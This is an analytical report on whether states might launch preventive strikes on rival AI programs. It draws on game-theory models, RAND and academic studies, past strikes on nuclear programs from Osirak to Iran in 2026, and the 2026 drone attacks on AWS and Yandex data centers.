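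Now suppose the state thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the breakthrough is real, rather than being certain that the shift is coming. If the breakthrough is a false alarm, the state will still have even odds next period, and the rival will have to offer it a deal worth 5 − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (5 − *c*), and the state prefers war only if *c* is below about 1.4. If the chance of a real breakthrough is below about 14 percent, the state prefers to wait even if *c* is zero, because what the rival will concede today is worth more than the expected loss from waiting.

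A strike on data centers would do less for the attacker than the decisive war in this example, because it would at best postpone the shift without settling who controls the stake. Suppose the state keeps half the stake for as long as the odds stay even and gets nothing afterward. A strike that delays the shift by two periods would then give it 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355, only about 0.36 more than accepting the rival's concession of 1.

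| The state's option | Worth it if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| Decisive war, shift certain | 4.0 |
| Decisive war, 50 percent chance of a shift | 3.2 |
| Decisive war, 20 percent chance of a shift | 1.4 |
| Strike that delays a certain shift by ten periods | 2.4 |
| Strike that delays a certain shift by two periods | 0.4 |

A strike is attractive because it might do the attacker much less harm than a war would. If the rival responds with a war, however, the attacker may suffer all the losses of a war and gain only the delay. In the example, the losses from a nuclear war could also easily exceed 5, which is all that the state could expect to win, and then no shift in power would justify starting one.

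### What RAND found

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is the most direct study of the question and examines three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash published an earlier working-paper version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They treat AGI as a political problem rather than a technical one and consider how governments might react if it arrives.

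The study concludes that the pressure to attack depends on how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond to numbers in the worked example. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight sooner or later doesn't avoid the losses of war by waiting, so it has more reason to choose the moment that suits it best.

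In a study quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, RAND researchers write that the danger of preventive war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. The pressure to attack eases if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have.

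Even frightened leaders would need some confidence that an attack would work. According to the study, they might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid a general war that might destroy them just as surely. They would have to believe all three at once, which helps explain why the study's estimate of the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

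It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works, which makes an attack look more necessary. AGI may also have given it better weapons and intelligence, so it would expect to lose less by attacking. The scenario Stokes imagined, in which China surges ahead and the United States strikes to stop it, is therefore less likely than an American strike to keep China from using a stolen AGI. That strike would defend a monopoly that the theft was about to end.

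Much of this depends on what leaders believe about AI. Clark argues that officials can't prepare for very powerful AI unless somebody tells them about it, but that those who are convinced may also be more willing to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it recommended a more aggressive response, one that would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. This offers some support for Clark's view, although an aggressive response need not be a military one, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences.

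Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), uses game theory and reaches a more pessimistic result. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, each of which makes the situation less stable.

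The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Fearon's 1995 paper suggests one possible explanation with the example of two gunslingers. Both may prefer living in peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, since a dead man can't retaliate in the next round. If superintelligence could permanently eliminate a rival, the prospect of future dealings would not restrain either state.

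Root's players do find reasons to cooperate once the model includes dangers to both countries, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals or being obtained by others. The results of any such game depend on the payoffs its designer chooses, so Root's game is more useful for showing which assumptions lead to sabotage than for predicting whether sabotage will happen.

### Whether leaders would act on the argument

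*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) takes the danger of preventive war seriously but gives several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start one. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI program may not be feasible. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

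The objection that leaders see superintelligence as science fiction is the weakest. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan does not show a considered belief in superintelligence, but it does suggest that leaders already think of AI as a contest with one winner. The objection that an attack risks nuclear retaliation is stronger, since it does not depend on leaders remaining skeptical. A president might be convinced that China was about to build superintelligence and still think that bombing China was the surest way to lose American cities.

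Leaders could also attack because of a false belief. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack if it believed its rival would soon have one that could. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives a similar warning in the same volume. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, worries most about the period before AGI arrives, when governments are guessing at each other's progress. She suggests that faster and more open development might be safer because it would shorten that period.

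A state would find it hard to avoid guessing at a rival's AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Outsiders can estimate a data center's size from satellite images, as Delaney notes, but they have much more trouble learning which algorithms it runs. In the worked example, doubt about the shift in power made war less attractive, but it can also make war more likely if each side overestimates its chances of winning and refuses a reasonable settlement.

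*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a rival's incentive to strike as an argument against racing to build superintelligence. Those who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. A government that expects superintelligence to bring enough power to justify a race can't consistently expect its rival to do nothing. A modest military advantage would reduce both the danger of an attack and the reason to race.

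Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a strike. They think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, just as the United States risked it in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. It would be most likely to take that risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. American aircraft had photographed the missiles in Cuba, but an AI system's progress might leave no comparable visible evidence.

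The temptation to strike would also be stronger if the two countries were already at war for another reason. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn violent because of the island's role in chipmaking. Two countries fighting over Taiwan would already be suffering some of the harm that now deters them from attacking each other's data centers, and Delaney thinks such attacks would then seem less outlandish.

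## What strikes on nuclear programs achieved

No state has bombed a rival's AI program to stop it from advancing, but several have bombed nuclear programs for that purpose. A strike delays a nuclear program if the targeted state has to repair or replace what it lost. Denial, meaning that the state never gets a bomb, is much harder because the attacker also has to keep the state from starting again.

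A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to around 90 percent, usually in fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and chemists separate it from the used fuel. Reactors are large, expensive and hard to hide, while centrifuges are small enough that a state can spread them over several sites or put them underground.

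### Osirak, 1981

In 1976 Iraq signed a contract with France for a reactor later known as Osirak. Iraq said it was for research, but Israeli leaders believed it was for making plutonium. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started running, and the UN Security Council condemned the raid.

According to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), an American military study, some estimates at the time put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb and others only a year or two. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin also feared losing the coming election to opponents who might not order the attack.

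The raid met the standard Israel set itself, as the Modern War Institute notes in *Operation Opera Redux*. It destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it. Whether this kept Iraq from getting a bomb is disputed.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter gives three reasons to doubt that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor set back Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Inspectors or French technicians would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried to make enough for a weapon. The attack may also have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. If Reiter is right about the first two, the raid caused little delay because Osirak was not going to produce a bomb soon anyway.

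Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. But it also forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult path on which it wasted a great deal of effort. Even so, by Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

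The Duelfer Report, the official American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, supports part of this. It states that the loss of the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

Israel's raid on Osirak didn't end Iraq's effort to build nuclear weapons, and it moved the work to places that Israel and the inspectors did not know about. Iraq might have sought nuclear weapons even if Israel had left Osirak alone, because Saddam had other reasons to want them. Iraq was at war with Iran, and Israel already had nuclear weapons.

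Iraq's nuclear program ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Coalition bombers missed large parts of the enrichment program during that war, and international inspectors had to find and destroy the rest, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Amos Yadlin, who flew in Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor and later ran Israeli military intelligence, has argued that Iraq and Syria never fully resumed their programs after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this. In Iraq's case the critics have the better evidence, because although Yadlin's claim is true of the reactor, the weapons program grew after the raid.

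### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it had housed a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and designed to make plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared away the ruins and put up another building. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

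No public evidence shows that Syria tried to build another reactor after Israel's raid, so this is the closest any single raid has come to denial. The conditions were unusually favorable. Syria had one reactor and needed foreign help to build it. Because the project was secret, President Bashar al-Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened, and Israel made this easier by not admitting to the raid until 2018.

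Luck may also have helped prevent a second Syrian program. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site, which might have stopped Assad from starting another program even if he had wanted one.

The United States had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program, partly because they hadn't found a plant for separating plutonium. Israel was willing to act on weaker evidence than the United States was.

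### Iran, June 2025

Iran had a far larger program than Iraq or Syria, and much of it was underground. Israel bombed it from June 13 to June 24, 2025, and killed several of its leading scientists. On June 22 the United States struck the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan, where Iran kept enriched uranium in tunnels.

President Trump announced that the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated they had set the program back by only a few months. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that this assessment was preliminary and marked "low confidence".

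Later evidence showed very heavy damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, run by former UN inspector David Albright, calculated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the institute saw no remaining way for the bombed plants to produce weapons-grade uranium.

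Part of the disagreement came from people answering different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* separates the time Iran would need to rebuild its program from the time it would need to make one weapon. Rebuilding three industrial plants could take years, but making a single weapon might take much less time because Iran had already enriched a lot of uranium, which the bombs may not have destroyed.

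The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the day the bombing started. Natural uranium contains about 139 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes the uranium-238. The ratio falls to two for every three at 60 percent enrichment and one for every nine at 90 percent, which is weapons grade. Iran had therefore already removed more than 99 percent of the uranium-238, and a fairly small number of centrifuges could enrich the material to weapons grade. The IAEA has not been able to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many spare centrifuges Iran has.

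In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it tried. Afterward, the agencies put the time at nine months to a year. Going by the middle of each range, the strikes added about six months.

That figure measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not how long the strikes delayed it. American agencies believe that Iran stopped designing warheads in 2003. Almost a year after the bombing, Reuters reported that the estimate was still nine months to a year, so Iran had not used the time to get closer to a bomb. How long the effect of the strikes lasts therefore depends partly on whether Iran chooses to rebuild, and a state that expects to be bombed again may decide to wait.

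### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Trump gave Iran's nuclear program as a main reason for the war, but American forces concentrated on the country's leadership, conventional forces and arms factories. Israel hit several nuclear targets. The IAEA identified damage from satellite images to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. The two sides agreed to a truce on April 7.

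More than two months after the war began, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. Analysts told Slattery and colleagues that there may have been few major nuclear targets left that anyone could destroy easily and safely. The enriched uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach, and officials had discussed sending soldiers in to take it.

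Albright's institute thought the war had achieved more. It concluded that the attacks had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn nuclear material into a working weapon by wrecking facilities and killing key staff, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Iran may still have the designs and test results but lack people who have done the work before. Outsiders have no good way to measure that loss, so the true setback could be longer than the intelligence estimate.

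By the fall of 2026, most of the program was still at a standstill. Sources told The Jerusalem Post in September that Iran was not running any centrifuges and could not easily reach its most enriched uranium. On October 27, Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no repairs at any damaged facility since June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

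That is a better result than many critics expected in 2025, but Iran was building elsewhere:

- The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* described fast reconstruction at Taleghan 2, a military site near Tehran where Iran is thought to have run bomb experiments two decades ago. This seems to contradict Grossi, but Taleghan 2 is not among the 22 facilities that Iran has declared to the IAEA, and Grossi may have been speaking only of those.
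- Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz.
- Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reported on new tunnels between Natanz and Isfahan. Albright's institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while another analyst thought the site looked like a missile base.

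Iran has also stopped letting inspectors see most of its program. Before June 2025, the IAEA regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants and measured its uranium. Inspectors have not been inside any of the bombed facilities since then, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), and the IAEA can't say where the uranium is.

A new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how much the inspectors lost. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still didn't know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

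After two bombing campaigns, the United States was still bargaining over Iran's enriched uranium. A draft agreement that American officials read to journalists in June would have required Iran at least to dilute it, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's top security official repeated in November that the uranium would stay in the country, and Trump said that any new attacks would "definitely" include Pickaxe Mountain. The Arms Control Association had warned years earlier that countries that bombed Iran might have to do so again, perhaps several times, without inspectors to finish the job.

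### Strikes that governments considered and rejected

The strikes that happened are a misleading sample, because governments tend to attack when they think it will be easy. Three cases in which governments held back more closely resemble a strike on a great power.

In 1963 President Kennedy was deeply worried about China's nuclear program. That July his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop it or at least accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, which would probably only buy time. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

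American intelligence was wrong about important parts of the program. In late August, analysts predicted that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. They also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A strike aimed mainly at plutonium production would have started a conflict with China and had little effect on the first bomb.

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, though few ways to deliver them. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, Soviet officials began hinting that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react. The Americans made clear they disapproved. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to prepare for war, and in September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing's airport and agreed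 to start talking. The threat appears to have helped bring China to negotiate, but historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into talks.

In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared options for bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the secretary of defense, believed American aircraft could destroy it. But North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and commanders estimated the first 90 days of a war would kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. American intelligence agencies also thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and a strike on Yongbyon would not have removed it.

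Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and opened the way to an agreement. North Korea froze its plutonium production, under inspection, for about eight years. But it also began a secret enrichment program, the agreement collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Diplomacy still delayed the plutonium program by years, while American agencies think the 2025 strikes added only a few months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

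India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of them every January.

### When states attack, and what they gain

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. To look for a general pattern, they compared these with the much larger number of cases in which a state could have targeted another's program but did not.

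In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace," Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps expected a state to consider attacking another country's nuclear program when it felt especially threatened by that country getting the bomb. They tested three signs of such a threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country with the program, and very different foreign policies.

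Past violence had a strong effect, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. In a logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, this coefficient would multiply the odds of an attack or a serious plan by *e*^2.845, or about 17. The estimate is very uncertain because such events are rare, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 times to more than 120 times. Other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same coefficient, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

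Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters states from attacking. States that feel sufficiently threatened will attack even if they expect serious consequences. Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, which fell outside their data, fits this well. Israel attacked even though it correctly expected missiles to hit its cities.

The finding is much less informative about an attack on China or the United States. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programs in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so these states could threaten only conventional retaliation. Their main analysis also counts serious plans to attack together with actual attacks. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop a government from planning an attack but still stop it from carrying one out, which is roughly what happened in Washington in 1994.

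*Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of the results of attacks on nuclear programs, covers any use of force by a state against facilities related to a weapons program if the purpose was to delay the bomb. This includes wartime raids, which are easy to overlook because historians usually treat them as part of a larger war.

Wartime strikes on nuclear programs have had uneven results. Allied saboteurs and bombers cut off Germany's supply of heavy water from Norway during the Second World War, but Germany had already given up on building a bomb in time to use it. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Iran later completed it with Russian help, and it started generating electricity in 2011. The 1991 bombing of Iraq missed much of the country's secret nuclear program.

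The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited preventive attacks can temporarily halt a program but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Both happened in Iraq after Israel's 1981 strike. Israel thought it had solved the problem, but Iraq's enrichment work then grew for years without outsiders understanding its scale.

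### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI programs resemble nuclear programs in some of the ways that matter for a strike, but the differences are large.

| | Nuclear programs | Frontier AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcest physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Services that millions of people and firms use daily |
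| What outsiders can see | Distinctive reactors; small, easily hidden centrifuges | Very large buildings, but little of the work inside |
| Rebuilding | Usually years | Depends mainly on the supply of chips and power |
| Nuclear weapons in the target state | None in any strike that went ahead | Both the United States and China have them |

Centrifuges are to enriched uranium roughly what chips are to model weights. Both machines do an enormous amount of work to make a product that remains usable if they are destroyed. In Iran, the bombs destroyed most of the centrifuges but apparently not the enriched uranium, so a program with no working enrichment plants could still be less than a year from a weapon. Weights are even harder to destroy, because a laboratory can copy them to another city in minutes, while Iran has to keep 441 kilograms of uranium somewhere. But weights lose their value as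 better models appear, whereas enriched uranium remains useful for as long as anyone is likely to want it.

Equipment may be a better target in an AI program than in a nuclear one. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but China is already short of advanced chips and would struggle to replace a large loss. A strike would therefore cause a longer delay, at least until China's chip factories improve.

Very few Iraqis would have noticed the loss of the Osirak reactor in their daily lives, but a large data center may serve banks, hospitals and ordinary users while also training a new model. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 affected customers who had nothing to do with the war. An attacker would find it harder to present a strike on a data center as limited than a strike on a reactor, and the target's government would face more public pressure to retaliate.

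Israel could identify the Osirak reactor because France had sold it openly, and the IAEA measured and reported how much uranium Iran had. Nobody inspects AI laboratories in this way, and satellite images show little beyond a data center's size. Photographs were not always enough to judge nuclear programs either. In 1964, American analysts had good photographs of some of China's main nuclear sites and still misjudged both the date of the test and the type of bomb.

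**Speed of rebuilding.** Iran had apparently not repaired its damaged enrichment plants 16 months after the June 2025 strikes. Over the same length of time, the computing power of the largest single AI site would grow almost fivefold if it keeps doubling every seven months. The chips lost in a strike could therefore soon be a small share of what a well-supplied country has. A country cut off from new chips would not recover so easily.

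A short delay also matters more in AI because the field moves faster. Six months means little to a nuclear program that has run for decades, but American AI models are only about seven months ahead, so a delay of that length could erase most of their lead. The attacker's own program might also suffer in the fighting.

Every publicly known strike on a nuclear weapons program has hit a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria could do little to retaliate against Israel for the raids of 1981 and 2007, and Iran's missiles killed people in Israel but could not destroy the country. The closest precedent for an attack on the AI program of the United States or China is therefore the attack on China that the Soviet Union considered in 1969. China then had only a small arsenal and little ability to deliver it, whereas it could now hit most large American cities.

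## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers in 2026, providing direct evidence of what drones and missiles do to them. None was trying to keep a rival from building advanced AI. The attacks caused months of disruption and permanently destroyed some data, but their effect on anyone's AI development is much harder to establish.

### What an attack can take away

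People who call data centers vulnerable may mean different things. An attack can interrupt a service, such as a bank's app or a chatbot. It can erase data or ruin chips. It can also reduce a country's ability to develop and run advanced AI, which would be the aim of a preventive strike.

An attack can cause one of these losses without the others. A power cut stops a service immediately, but the service can return when the power does. A fire may destroy the disks that hold a company's records, but the company can recover the records if it keeps a copy in another city. A damaged chip has no backup copy, so its owner has to repair it or buy another. Losing chips may barely slow a country's AI program if they were old or made up a small share of its total.

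News reports mostly describe lost service because users notice it within minutes. Companies eventually have to tell their customers about lost data, but they can often keep quiet about ruined chips, so outsiders have to guess at the effect on AI.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones". The zones in a region are separate enough that one accident should not disable two of them, but they all lie within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one zone fails, the others take over its work.

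This works very well against accidents. If each of three zones were down 0.1 percent of the time (an invented figure) and failed independently of the others, two or more would be down together about 0.0003 percent of the time, or roughly a minute and a half per year. The calculation doesn't apply in a war because an enemy can choose to hit several zones on the same day.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, which AWS had designed to survive the loss of one. Bahrain also lost a zone. Three large Emirati banks, two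 payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem reported disruptions, and AWS advised its customers to move their work out of the Gulf.

The damage seemed limited at first. Chan noted on March 3 that earlier AWS software failures had caused outages around the world, while this one was local. But software failures usually end within hours, and the Gulf outage went on for months. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. That spring AWS told customers that its UAE region could not reliably support their applications, though some still worked. *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that repairs would take months.

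Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in the summer, after a ceasefire with the United States collapsed. Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported that the attack had no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere.

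On September 15, AWS announced that data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one zone of the UAE region was unrecoverable, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

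AWS described its losses as lost data and access, so it is unclear how many chips it lost. There is no sign that the attacks slowed AI development at Amazon or at Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips. The very large site that Amazon runs for Anthropic is in the United States. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, and that its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, after the first attacks.

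The slow recovery in the Gulf is therefore a poor measure of how fast a determined owner could rebuild. Amazon could serve its customers from other places, and it had little reason to rush expensive equipment into buildings that Iran might hit again. A government that had lost its main site for training AI would treat the repairs as an emergency.

Iran may also have misjudged what was running in the data centers, though it had no trouble finding the buildings. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had picked the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that AWS kept sensitive government work in facilities inside the United States, though contractors' data might have been at the Gulf sites.

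### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centers

Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine disrupted internet service and television broadcasts shortly before Ukraine did the same to Russia. The Ukrainian government had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

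Ukraine's main target was Yandex, which provides Russians with a search engine, maps, taxis, email and cloud computing. Kyiv called its attacks retaliation for Russia's. Benson (2026) points out in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that they also fit a broader campaign against the Russian economy. Ukraine had already been hitting oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses.

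| Date in October 2026 | Location | Owner | What is known of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire; operations stopped completely |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Part of the site disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site offline |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Little disclosed |
| 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Little disclosed |

The Sberbank site was also meant to be a center for the bank's AI work. It was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so the attack probably reduced the bank's future capacity more than its current service.

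Yandex coped fairly well with the loss of Sasovo. It moved work to its other data centers, although it warned cloud customers that they might not be able to add capacity. NetBlocks, which monitors the internet, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal that day (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Ukraine then hit Yandex's largest data center, at Kaluga, and another at Vladimir. Yandex had rehearsed for losing one of its six data centers to an accident, but within four days it had lost all or part of three.

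The outages spread far beyond Yandex. Russians had trouble with taxis, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Russian policy made the outages worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, where Ukrainian drones could reach it.

Yandex restored its most important features first and was still repairing other services when it reported the data loss on November 10. It could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, which could amount to about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex blamed "critical damage to equipment" and the customers' lack of backups. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing. Yandex has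 since changed its default backup settings, according to Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026).

In both the Gulf and Russia, the customers who suffered permanent losses had kept everything in one place. An AI developer could easily avoid this by keeping copies of its model weights elsewhere, since the weights of even a very large model take up only a few terabytes.

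Replacing equipment takes longer than restoring a backup. Experts consulted by the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* estimated that Yandex would need about six months. Most experts in *Fortune*'s account expected repairs to take months or even years. In late October, Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### Whether Yandex's supercomputers survived

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers built with Nvidia A100 chips. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021. American export controls now make the chips very hard for Russia to replace.

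T-invariant, an independent Russian science publication, consulted four computing specialists after the attacks, and all four were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) gives their reasoning in English. They thought smoke could ruin machines that the flames never reached. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so enough of it on a circuit board can cause short circuits. Other substances in smoke corrode metal. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. T-invariant warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI by November.

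On October 26 Yandex made its first public comment on the three supercomputers. It said that the attacks had not damaged them, and that it had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they would go back to running Yandex's services and training its language models "once brought back online", so they were not running at the time.

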